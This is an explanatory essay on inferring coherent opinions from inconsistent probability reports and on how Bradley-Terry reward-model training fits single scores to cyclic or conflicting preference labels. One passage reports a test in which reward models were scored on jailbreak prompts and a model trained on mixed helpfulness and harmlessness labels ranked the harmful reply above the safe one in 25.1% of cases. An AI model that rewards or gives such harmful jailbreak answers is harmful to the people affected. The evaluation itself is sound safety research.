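An analyst who stores only the repaired forecasts cannot tell how much each one was changed. A forecaster who says 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.7 for "A or B" has made the opposite mistake to the first forecaster's, and one twice as large, yet her nearest coherent set is also 0.467, 0.367 and 0.833. Someone who says 0.3, 0.2 and 1 ends up with the same set, and a careful forecaster might have given exactly those repaired numbers without any correction. The analyst could distinguish these four people by also keeping their original answers, which would mean storing three more numbers per person.

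## Inferring the opinion behind inconsistent reports

When a surveyor measures the three angles of a triangular field, the measurements rarely add up to exactly 180 degrees. She assumes that they are slightly off and uses geometry to work out the most likely true angles. Lindley, Tversky and Brown proposed treating stated probabilities the same way, as imperfect measurements of a coherent opinion, in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1978), a technical report that preceded their 1979 paper.

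A surveyor can measure the same angle again, but a forecaster who is asked the same question twice will remember her first answer, so her second is hardly independent of it. Questions about related events must therefore replace repeated measurements.

The problem arose in practice for an official at the US Federal Energy Administration, who had to give Congress probabilistic estimates of energy demand (Brown and Lindley, 1978, *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*). He could estimate the demand for lighting in Northwest schools by multiplying students by bulbs per student and hours per bulb, updating a 1968 study, or extrapolating from a survey of Washington, D.C. There were up to a dozen such methods for a single figure, and their results sometimes differed by a factor of three or more. Agencies had often presented whichever estimate they thought best and suppressed the others. An official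 who wants to defend one figure before Congress needs to explain how the estimates went wrong, and the nearest coherent set of estimates doesn't provide that explanation.

### The world, the opinion and the report

The model has a judge, who states probabilities, and an observer, who tries to interpret them. The observer can be another person or the judge herself, thinking more carefully. The observer is uncertain about whether the event will happen, what the judge's coherent opinion is, and what the judge will report, and needs a probability distribution for each.

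To infer a judge's coherent opinion from her report, an investigator needs three inputs. The first is the investigator's own probability for the event before hearing from the judge. The second is the distribution of the judge's coherent opinion given what will happen, such as what a meteorologist would think the day before rain and the day before dry weather. This describes how much the judge knows. The third is the distribution of the report given the opinion, which describes how well the judge turns her opinion into numbers. Lindley and colleagues assume that the report depends on the world only through the opinion. If a meteorologist thinks rain has a 0.7 chance and misstates it, whether her number is too high or too low does not depend on tomorrow's weather.

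From these three distributions Bayes' theorem can answer either of two questions. The internal approach asks what the judge thinks:

P(opinion given report) ∝ P(report given opinion) × P(opinion)

The external approach asks what the observer should believe about the event:

P(event given report) ∝ P(report given event) × P(event)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In the external approach, P(report given event) averages over all the opinions the judge might have held.

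### Why 0.6 and 0.3 can mean 0.65 or 0.77

Lindley and colleagues work through the case of a judge who assigns a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.3 to its not happening. They use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0.5 and changes sign when an event is swapped for its negation. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which suits normally distributed errors, and they allow for smaller errors in probability near 0 and 1, where people's answers vary less in absolute terms.

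In log-odds the two reports are 0.41 and −0.85. If the judge's opinion is coherent, log-odds of −0.85 that the event won't happen are the same as log-odds of 0.85 that it will. The observer therefore has two readings of the same quantity, 0.41 and 0.85. If the errors are unbiased, independent and equally large, and the observer knows little about the judge's opinion beforehand, her best estimate is the average, 0.63, which is a probability of 0.65. Averaging the two readings also halves the variance of the error. If each reading's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, a range of two standard deviations either way runs from 0.50 to 0.69 in probability using the first report alone, and from 0.59 to 0.71 using both.

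For the external answer, the observer must also describe how much the judge knows. In the example she starts from a probability of 0.5. She expects the judge's log-odds to average +1 (a probability of 0.73) for events that will happen and −1 (0.27) for events that won't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Write q₁ and q₂ for the two reported log-odds, μ for the average of 1, τ for its standard deviation and σ for the standard deviation of the reporting error. The observer's log-odds for the event are

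2μ(q₁ − q₂) / (σ² + 2τ²)

which comes to about 1.2, or a probability of 0.77. Put another way, this pair of reports is about 3.4 times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, and odds of 3.4 to 1 are a probability of 0.77.

So 0.65 estimates what the judge thinks, and 0.77 is what the observer should think after allowing for the judge's timidity. Under these assumptions, events that the judge privately puts at 0.65 happen about 78% of the time. Lindley and colleagues give an extreme case, a meteorologist who always says 0.6 before a rainy day and 0.4 before a dry one. Anyone who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6, although the meteorologist isn't. If the observer instead expected average log-odds of +0.5 and −0.5, the judge's coherent opinions would be calibrated, with events happening as often as those opinions imply. The external answer would then also be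 0.65.

The external answer is riskier. It lies outside the range of 0.6 to 0.7 set by the two reports, and the dominance theorem doesn't guarantee that it will reduce the error. If the event fails to happen, moving to 0.77 and 0.23 raises the summed squared error from 0.85 to 1.19, whereas moving to 0.65 and 0.35 lowers the error whether or not the event happens. An observer who answers 0.77 is relying on her description of the judge, so she needs to have seen the judge's record.

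Unlike coherentization, both approaches can also revise reports that contain no contradiction. In another example, with a larger reporting error, the internal approach revises a single report of 0.82 to 0.80, and the external approach revises it to 0.92.

### The nearest coherent set as a special case

Suppose that every report has an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation σ, and that the observer's prior is flat, so that she considers every coherent opinion equally likely beforehand. For stated probabilities s1, …, sn and a coherent opinion p1, …, pn, the posterior probability of the opinion is then proportional to

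exp(−[(s1 − p1)² + … + (sn − pn)²] / 2σ²)

This is largest where the sum of squares is smallest, which is at the coherent set of probabilities nearest to the judge's answers by squared distance. Least-squares coherentization therefore gives the estimate a Bayesian would choose if she knew nothing beforehand about the judge's opinion and considered all the answers equally unreliable.

Treating the answers as an underlying opinion plus error lets the analyst change the assumptions about the error. Squared distance corrected the election forecaster's 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.9 for "A or B" by equal amounts. If the last answer's error has twice the standard deviation of the others, its correction is four times as large as each of theirs, giving 0.433, 0.333 and 0.767. Lindley and colleagues suggest asking the judge for a range around each answer to learn how large the errors are likely to be.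 In their example, a judge's 0.5 for a coin landing heads won't change much on reflection, but a probability that a thumbtack lands on its head could change a lot.

The mathematical arguments left the choice of distance partly open, and it also becomes an empirical question about people's errors. One man gave probabilities for five possible causes of his death that added up to 0.83 instead of 1. If his errors were the same size in probability, each answer should rise by 0.034. If they were the same size in log-odds, the answers should rise by between 0.01 and 0.06, and the 0.08 he gave to an unnatural death should rise by only 0.01.

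When the least-squares repair runs into a limit, it still gives the most probable opinion under the Bayesian model, but not the average opinion. In the weather example, the nearest coherent set gave a cold, dry day a probability of exactly zero. The average of all the opinions she could hold gives such a day some chance, because coherent opinions can put its probability above zero but never below. The average seems more sensible, since one slightly inconsistent set of reports is a poor reason to rule out a kind of weather.

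### Related questions as extra readings

Lindley and colleagues' main practical proposal is to ask about other events as well as the one of interest. In their example, a judge directly estimates the probability of a major energy crisis in the United States within a decade at 0.7. She also estimates it at 0.5 if effective new methods of using solar energy appear and 0.8 if they don't, and gives the new methods a probability of 0.5. Her indirect estimate from these answers is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

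If the three answers about the crisis have independent errors of equal variance, and the 0.5 for solar energy is exact, the indirect figure has half the error variance of the direct figure because it averages two answers. It therefore gets twice the weight, and the reconciled probability is (0.7 + 2 × 0.65) / 3, or about 0.67. Its precision, which is one divided by its error variance, is three times that of the direct figure. If the judge is also unsure about solar energy, the precision is still 2.7 times as high.

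A few extra questions produce these large gains, but the gains depend heavily on the errors being independent. Someone who overrates the danger of an oil embargo will probably overrate it in all three answers. With correlations of 0.5 between the errors, the reconciled probability is still 0.67 but the precision rises by only 50%, and with correlations of 0.9 it rises by about 7%. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence would therefore report the right probability here with far too much confidence, and couldn't detect the mistake from the probability itself. Lindley and colleagues concede that people may find such correlations too hard to judge, and suggest asking for upper and lower limits instead.

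With many overlapping questions, the observer needs a computer. Paaß (2013), in *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence*, represents a coherent opinion by a sample of possible worlds. His algorithm makes small random changes to the sample and tends to keep changes that improve the fit to the reports, with more reliable reports given more weight. It produces a distribution of coherent opinions instead of a single repaired set, so the observer can see how tightly the reports constrain each probability.

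### Errors that lean towards 0.5

The worked examples assume that a judge's errors average out to zero. Experiments on probability judgment suggest that they don't. People tend to avoid extreme answers, overestimating small probabilities and underestimating large ones.

A simple model of memory can produce this pattern. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that a person estimates the chance of rain by counting remembered days on which it rained, and misreads each day with a small probability d. If the true proportion in memory is P, her average report is

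P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

With d = 0.1, a P of 0.9 is reported as 0.82 on average, 0.1 is reported as 0.18, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. The misreadings are random, but they raise the average when rainy days are rare because most of the days that can be misread are dry.

If P is treated as the judge's coherent opinion, the model can replace the assumption that reports are unbiased, which changes what counts as a good repair. Suppose a judge's opinion about three election candidates is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With d = 0.1, her average reports are 0.74, 0.18 and 0.18, which add up to 1.10. Moving to the nearest coherent set subtracts 0.033 from each report, which lowers the favorite to 0.71, further from the 0.8 she believes. Reversing the model's formula with (report − d) / (1 − 2d) recovers all three opinions. With only two candidates, opinions of 0.9 and 0.1 become average reports of 0.82 and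 0.18, which add up to 1, so a consistency check doesn't detect the bias.

To test the model, Costello and Watts looked for sums in which the bias should cancel. One is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which is zero under the laws of probability. In the first experiment, 83 people estimated the chances of various kinds of Irish weather on a scale from 0 to 100. This sum averaged 0.66, even though people committed the conjunction fallacy, rating "A and B" as likelier than one of its parts, in 49% of cases. In a second experiment, with 66 people, the same sum averaged −3.90 and another sum that should also be zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts combine these into an average of −0.01, which is close to zero only because the two sums deviate in opposite directions.

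The model predicts that other sums will leave one or two units of d uncancelled, and their averages were close to the predicted values. People whose sums implied more noise also committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of this correlation is built in, though, because some of the sums include the difference between the answers for "A and B" and for A, and people commit the fallacy when their answer for "A and B" is higher.

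Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same average reports from a different cause. In their model, a person recalls or imagines a few cases and counts them correctly, but adjusts the count because the sample is small. One successful throw at a fairground coconut, for example, shouldn't convince her that every throw will succeed. She acts as if she had also seen β extra successes and β extra failures, so after S successes in N cases she reports (S + β) / (N + 2β). With β = 1, one success in one throw becomes 2/3. The average report has the same form as before, with d = β / (N + 2β), so eight cases and β = 1 give a d of 0.1. In this model, the correction that makes estimates from small samples more accurate also makes the reports incoherent.

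Undoing the bias requires knowing which model is right. For example, the reversed formula turns a report of 0.9 with d = 0.1 into 1. If the judge misread a large store of memories in which it always rained, 1 is exactly her opinion. But if she recalled eight rainy days out of eight and cautiously reported 0.9, the formula removes her caution and returns certainty based on only eight days.

Zhu and colleagues compared the models on conditional probabilities, where their predictions differ. They asked 59 students about closely related descriptions of the weather, "icy" and "frosty" or "normal" and "typical". Under the noise model, eight combinations of the answers should average zero, but seven differed from zero in the direction that the sampler predicts. The sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 students, and the noise model best fitted those of 18. In a second experiment, with 84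 students and less closely related descriptions, the sampler best fitted 52 and the noise model 32. When Zhu and colleagues fitted individual answers instead of averages, the sampler did better only if they assumed that people draw few samples. If they allowed more samples, the noise model did as well as the sampler in the first experiment and fitted more people in the second.

In *The samplr package*, Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) include both models in a survey of sampling accounts of cognition and note that the two make different predictions about how the spread of a person's answers varies with the average answer. They also cite findings that answers for an event and its negation can add up to more than 1, which neither model in its basic form predicts on average. The evidence is strong enough to reject unbiased errors as a general assumption, but analysts have no settled alternative.

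### Whether there is an opinion to recover

The internal approach estimates a person's coherent opinion, but the person may not have one. Brown and Lindley ask whether there is a single best way to reconcile everything in someone's head, an idea they call "unique rationality". They find it appealing that infinite care would lead to one right answer, and they consider a person who starts life with a uniform prior and updates it perfectly on everything she perceives. They also have a professional reason to hope for a right answer, because it is hard to put a value on an actual analysis without a correct one to compare it with. They call the conclusion that an actual analysis has no value unacceptable to "those of us who make their living doing decision analysis".

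Some evidence suggests that people have an underlying opinion. The cancelling sums in Costello and Watts's experiments would be a strange coincidence if people's answers didn't come from something coherent. Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, found that people's confidence in related statements was coherent more often than chance would produce, except in a setting known to cause the conjunction fallacy. But above-chance coherence is weak evidence, and the sums cancel only on average. In the first weather experiment, the sum that averaged 0.66 had a standard deviation of 27 points.

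The best counterexample comes from Brown and Lindley themselves. An official helping to set rules for nuclear waste judged one death to be as bad as 20 cases of sterility, and one child being born with a disability to be as bad as two deaths. Together these imply that one such birth is as bad as 40 cases of sterility, but when asked to compare the two directly, he said 1.1. He had been thinking about population growth when he compared sterility with death, and about the anguish of the people affected when he compared it with disability. Treating 40 and 1.1 as two noisy readings and averaging their logarithms would give about 6.6, which reflects neither line of thought. Once someone pointed out the conflict, he resolved it fairly easily by considering both effects in every comparison. He seems to have formed an opinion then, rather than uncovered one he already had.

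Brown and Lindley also sketch an alternative that starts from the reports. The judge says how far each answer might shift on further reflection, and the repair makes the largest changes to the answers that might shift furthest. They admit that this may be circular, because it doesn't specify what kind of reflection counts, and reflection that removes inconsistencies is what they are trying to define.

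The external approach avoids the problem because the observer can use the reports without inferring the opinion behind them, much as people forecast rain from a barometer. The observer only needs to know how often this judge makes such reports before events that happen and before events that don't. Suppose the judge gave roughly 0.6 and 0.3 for 34 of the last 100 events that happened and for 10 of the last 100 that didn't. The likelihood ratio is 3.4, so an observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 moves to 0.77.

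This reply requires the observer to be coherent herself, and one can fairly ask why she should be when the judge isn't. Lindley and colleagues answer that the regress has to stop somewhere, and that a person with time, pencil and paper can often sort out her own inconsistencies. The observer also needs outcomes, or at least a well-founded view of the judge's skill. Most preference labels are never checked against an outcome, so fitting Bradley-Terry scores to them is an internal approach, and the whole objection applies to it. The fit treats each label as a noisy reading of hidden scores.

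### Panels of experts

An observer with several advisers and a decision to make needs the external approach. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) say in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* that analysts have rarely used it, partly because it wasn't part of a suitable procedure for questioning experts. Their paper adds it to the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and then revise their own.

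Their model puts experts who reasoned alike into the same group and assumes that their answers are more strongly correlated. In a simulated example based on a real study, ten experts give the probability that a pump will fail in a flood. Eight say between 0.33 and 0.49, and the other two, who reasoned differently, say 0.09 and 0.11. The plain average is 0.35, but the reconciled probability is 0.30 because the model gives eight experts who share a line of reasoning less weight than eight independent ones. In the energy example the correlations changed only the precision, but here they also change the estimate because the groups are unequal in size.

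Wilson and colleagues also tested a version without groups on 45 past studies, in which experts had estimated quantities whose true values the organizers knew. They compared the methods by the log score, which is higher when a forecast gave more probability density to the true value. Their analysis gives a probability of 0.999 that reconciliation scores better on average than weighting the experts equally. The probability that it scores better than an established method, which weights experts by their results on test questions, is only 0.66.

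This is good evidence for Bayesian pooling, but it has little to do with incoherence. Each expert gave one probability for the pump, or a low, middle and high estimate for a quantity, so the experts had little chance to contradict themselves. In a study of dam erosion that Wilson and colleagues examine closely, the experts' ranges were too narrow and the reconciled ranges were much wider, which probably explains much of the improvement. The model for events also assumes that the experts' probabilities center on the true one, so if they are all biased towards 0.5, adding more experts will not remove the bias.

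### What the inference throws away

In the basic model, the precision of the inferred opinion depends only on how large the observer assumed the errors to be, not on how much the reports conflict. A judge who gives an event 0.6 and its negation 0.4 has a reconciled probability of 0.60. A judge who gives them 0.9 and 0.8 has the same reconciled probability, with the same precision. If the standard deviation of each error is 0.2 in log-odds, the second judge's contradiction is more than twelve standard deviations from what the model predicts, and the most likely explanation is that she misunderstood the question. Brown and Lindley criticized a formula they had used to pool estimates for the same reason, since it ignored how far apart the estimates were, even when their ranges didn't overlap.

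An observer can avoid this by estimating the size of the errors from the contradictions, much as Costello and Watts estimate each person's noise from sums that don't cancel. A large contradiction then lowers her confidence in everything the judge reported. But she needs many more than two answers from the same judge to estimate this.

The external approach discards more, because its result is the observer's opinion rather than the judge's. An observer who starts at 0.5 hears the judge report 0.6 and 0.3 and concludes 0.77. Another observer, who has the same view of the judge's skill but starts at 0.2, concludes 0.46 from the same reports. If each records only the final probability, a later reader will see two forecasts on opposite sides of 0.5 and won't be able to tell that they rest on the same reports.

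## Fitting one reward score to contradictory preference labels

Training a reward model is itself a way of repairing incoherent preference labels. The labels can contain cycles, and raters can disagree, but the trained model's scores always give a single consistent ranking of the replies to each prompt. Developers usually treat this step as ordinary model fitting, so they rarely check how far the scores depart from the labels or what information was lost.

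### Matching totals instead of pairs

Suppose raters compare every pair of replies n times and choose reply i over reply j in a share p(i, j) of the comparisons. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing a reply that leads by x points. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. The logarithm of that product is the sum, over all pairs, of

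n × [p(i, j) ln σ(r(i) − r(j)) + p(j, i) ln σ(r(j) − r(i))]

Training looks for the scores that make this sum as large as possible. Raising r(i) slightly changes the sum at a rate of n times

the total, over all opponents j, of p(i, j) − σ(r(i) − r(j))

At the best scores this rate is zero for every reply, so each reply's predicted shares of wins, added up over its opponents, equal the total of its actual shares. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves this for Elo chess ratings, which use the same formula on a different scale. Two datasets with the same totals get the same scores, even if their individual pairs differ.

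Suppose the preferences form a pure cycle, in which raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A 70% of the time each. Every reply wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, for a total of 1. Equal scores are the best fit because they predict 50% against each rival, which also totals 1. The reward model's average penalty is then 0.693 per label, the same as for coin flips, while a model that stored "70%" for each pair would have a penalty of 0.611.

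Very different groups of raters lead to the same three equal scores.

| Raters | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal thirds rank them A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Everyone has the same 70% cycle | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The raters split into equal thirds are those in Condorcet's paradox. Their percentages are coherent because a single distribution over three rankings produces them. The 70% cycle is incoherent because its three shares add up to 210%. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the shares can't add up to more than 200% if every rater follows a ranking. Bradley-Terry fitting removes both cycles, so it removes some disagreement between consistent people as well as incoherence.

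Fitting one score can also change preferences that contain no cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues show that scores fit the data exactly only if the log-odds around every triple (A over B, B over C, C over A) add up to zero. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, an exact fit requires A to beat C about 84% of the time. If raters choose A over C 95% of the time instead, the fitted probabilities are 75%, 75% and 90%, none of which matches the raters' choices. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes the same point about real-world games, which its full title calls "transitive, not additive".

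Sometimes the fit even predicts the wrong favorite. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs, three of which beat each other in a cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat one with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. The ratings reversed two of these results, making the policy version a 59% favorite over the value version and the value version a 58% favorite over Zen.

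When preferences are cyclic, the ranking also depends on which comparisons are in the dataset. If raters with the 70% cycle compare A and B twice as often as the other pairs, the best scores are 0.16 for A, 0 for C and −0.16 for B. Doubling the comparisons between B and C instead would put B on top. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), this dependence also means that ratings may never settle if organizers choose each match based on the current ratings.

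These results assume that every reply has its own freely adjustable score. A real reward model is a neural network that computes scores from text, so it also averages over similar replies to similar prompts, and contradictions between their labels cancel in much the same way. Direct preference optimization trains the AI system on the labels without a separate reward model, but it still repairs contradictions because, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

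### Measuring what the scores leave out

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, that splits pairwise data into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. It starts with one number for each pair, Y(i, j), which says how strongly raters prefer i to j and changes sign when the pair is reversed. This could be an average difference in star ratings or, to match the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing i. HodgeRank then finds the scores that minimize the sum of

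(Y(i, j) − (s(i) − s(j)))²

over all the pairs that raters compared, with more weight on pairs that they compared more often.

Suppose raters choose reply A over reply B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 50% of the time. The log-odds for these pairs are 1, 1 and 0. When all pairs have equal weight, a reply's score is the sum of its log-odds against the other replies, divided by the number of replies. A scores (1 + 0)/3 = 1/3, B scores (−1 + 1)/3 = 0, and C scores (0 − 1)/3 = −1/3.

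| Pair | Log-odds in the data | Difference between scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A over C | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Sum of squares | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The leftover column is a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A each at a strength of 2/3. The fitted and cyclic parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. The cyclic part accounts for 4/3 of the total of 2, so the scores leave out two thirds of the squared signal. They predict that raters will choose A over B 58% of the time and A over C 66% of the time. Maximizing the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives nearly the same scores, 0.32, 0 and −0.32, but doesn't measure the part left out.

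Jiang and colleagues call the discarded share the cyclicity ratio, and offer the size of the leftover as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. For the 70% cycle the ratio is 1, because scores explain none of it. Jiang and colleagues also connect the leftover to currency trading. If Y(i, j) is the logarithm of an exchange rate, its sum around a triangle of currencies is the logarithm of what a trader has after exchanging one unit all the way around. If the sum is zero, nobody can profit from the loop, so the size of the leftover measures roughly what a money pump would exploit.

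The method can also locate the inconsistency. In one of their examples, gourmets' preferences may form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all gourmets prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them. When raters haven't compared every pair, preferences can also form a cycle of four or more items even though every triangle is consistent, so checking triangles isn't always enough.

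Jiang and colleagues tried this on six films rated by Netflix customers. They report a cyclicity ratio of 0.30 using the share of customers who preferred each film in a pair, 0.77 using differences in star ratings, and 1.15 using ratios of star ratings. The last figure can't be right for a least-squares fit, because the residual can't be larger than the original signal, and this casts some doubt on the other two. Their account of where the inconsistencies lie is more convincing. The largest ones involved the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*, and those two films swapped places depending on how the researchers computed the ranking.

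### The same geometry as coherentization

HodgeRank repairs log-odds the same way squared distance repaired the election forecaster's three probabilities. The log-odds for A over B and for B over C should add up to the log-odds for A over C. This condition defines a plane in three dimensions, and HodgeRank moves the three values to the nearest point on it. The sum is off by 2, so each value moves by a third of that, or 0.667, just as each of the forecaster's answers moved by a third of her discrepancy. In both cases, the equal split is only a convention.

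Bradley-Terry fitting is a version of this with a different distance. Minimizing its penalty is the same as minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the raters' choice shares to the fitted probabilities. Pettigrew requires the divergence in the opposite direction for a guaranteed gain in accuracy.

The more important difference is that every possible election outcome is coherent, while raters' real preferences may not fit any set of scores. Moving a forecast to the nearest coherent set of probabilities therefore can't take it further from the truth. With raters, the projection brings noisy log-odds closer to their real preferences if those preferences fit a set of scores, but moves the log-odds away from them if the labels accurately record a stable cycle.

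### What a score means when raters disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of being preferred to the other replies.

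The result follows because each reply's predicted total matches its actual total. If A has a higher score than B, the model gives A a better chance than B against any other reply, and favors A when the two are compared. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited and spread evenly over all pairs, and that training can set each reply's score freely.

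The Borda count can score one reply above another that most raters prefer. Suppose three raters rank three replies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to both B and C. But when we add up the shares of raters who prefer a reply to each of the other two, A gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and B gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so training pushes the AI system towards B. Without C in the dataset, A would have scored higher than B, 0.6 to 0.4.

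Raters who understood this could exploit it by misreporting their rankings. If the three who like A best ranked the replies A, C, B, the total for B would fall to 0.8 and A would come first. Jiang and colleagues discuss an alternative, Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices. This rule would put A first even with honest rankings, but no fast general method is known for computing the ranking it picks.

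A more serious problem is that a Borda count doesn't measure how much each choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, worth −1 unit to each, and worth 10 units to each of the other 20%. Including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so the reply without it scores about 1.4 points higher.

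The ranking matches average value if the hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to each reply's value. Outside such cases, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover average value, because the students' labels would look the same whether the grant information was worth 10 units to them or 2. Similarly, Raheja and Pochhi report that an analyst can't identify the mix of preferences across groups of raters from pairwise labels alone, and needs rankings of at least three replies.

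Siththaranjan and colleagues also show the effect in real data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines labels from raters who chose the more helpful reply with labels from raters who chose the less harmful one. The team trained one reward model on each set of labels and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used in training | Harmful reply scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
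|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model seems to have traded one goal off against the other at a rate nobody chose. The two sets of raters were answering different questions, so they hadn't contradicted each other. The proposed remedy gives each reply a distribution of scores, which is wide when a reply is both very helpful and very harmful. In the best version, judging replies by the low end of the distribution cut the 25.1% to 13.4% but reduced accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

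### Removing contradictory labels before training

Developers can also repair the labels before fitting any scores. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) test this most directly in *ELSPR*, using labels from a language model rather than from people. For each question, the model compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers drew its preferences as arrows between answers. They then looked for groups in which a chain of arrows leads from any answer to any other. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins, much like a Borda count, and discarded the labels that disagreed with this ranking. About 80% of the data remained.

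A smaller model trained on the cleaned labels had 50.5% of answers in cycles, compared with 64.3% for one trained on the raw labels. But its agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6%. There may have been little room for improvement, since Yu and colleagues cite human agreement rates as low as 65.7% on such tasks.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains from a more elaborate process. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective. The best model, with 8 billion parameters, averages 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model they tested, which has 70 billion parameters.

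The first stage covers up to a million pairs and runs for eight rounds. Language models describe each pair, including how objective and how controversial the choice is, and write a guideline for judging it. Human annotators label some of the pairs, using search engines and other AI systems to check facts and run code. In each round, the team trains a reward model on labels from language models and tests it on the human ones. Where the reward model makes mistakes, the team pulls similar pairs from the pool and has language models relabel them, with human-labeled examples in the prompt.

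The second stage processes the remaining millions of pairs without human annotators. A pair stays if its existing label matches the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, language models judge it again. The team also trains a "gold" reward model on human-verified labels only. A second filter keeps a label if it matches the gold model's prediction and either the language models' judgment or the best reward model's prediction. In an experimental version, the team reversed the rejected labels and added the pairs back, which raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6.

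Liu and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that are partly cyclic, and present the filters as a way to find and resolve cycles. The filters remove cycles because a reward model gives each reply one score, so labels that all agree with the same reward model can't form a cycle. They remove a cycle whether it was a mistake or something raters would have kept repeating.

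### Whether consistency deserves the credit

Several experiments by Liu and colleagues help separate the effect of consistency from other causes. In one, they trained reward models on an early version of the data, after eight rounds of curation by different methods.

| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No curation | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
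| The same, with rejected labels reversed and added back | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected labels reversed and added back | 83.0 |

Automatic filtering also makes labels agree with a single set of scores, but it accounts for only about two of the eleven points. Reversing rejected labels adds four points with human guidance and almost none without it. This makes sense if the labels that the human-guided filter rejects are usually wrong.

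Liu and colleagues checked this by showing people a sample of the filtered pairs. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the two-model filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering together, people agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversed ones. Both filters enforce agreement with reward models, so the difference must come from how good those models are. These agreement rates measure whether labels match human judgment and don't count cycles, although Liu and colleagues cite them as evidence that the pipeline resolves conflicts.

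Another experiment varied the information and tools given to human annotators. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the descriptions and guidelines, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and other tools as well. Looking up a fact or running a program mainly makes a label more accurate, though better-informed annotators may also have been more consistent.

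Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from correcting wrong labels, and greater consistency is largely a side effect. The data suit this kind of correction, since Liu and colleagues classify about three quarters of the pairs as objective. Two contradictory labels usually mean that one is wrong if the question is about coding, but both might be fair if it asks for a poem. The gains also extend to questions without right answers. On 16,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous AI replies, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 77.3, compared with 64.2 for the earlier 70-billion-parameter one.

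Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has drawbacks. Their annotators followed a guideline for each pair instead of stating their own preferences, which they say "may not fully capture minority preferences". Annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which reply was better, so the dataset has fewer close calls than real use would. Liu and colleagues also warn that not all the discarded labels were wrong.

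### The case for a single score

A single score per reply is easy to use. A developer can choose the best of 64 replies with 64 scores, whereas comparing every pair would take 2,016 comparisons. A reward model can also score a reply that nobody has compared with anything. Reinforcement learning requires this because the AI system keeps producing new replies. *On the Limitations of Elo* proposes richer scores but acknowledges that they are harder to interpret than one number per player when the game isn't transitive.

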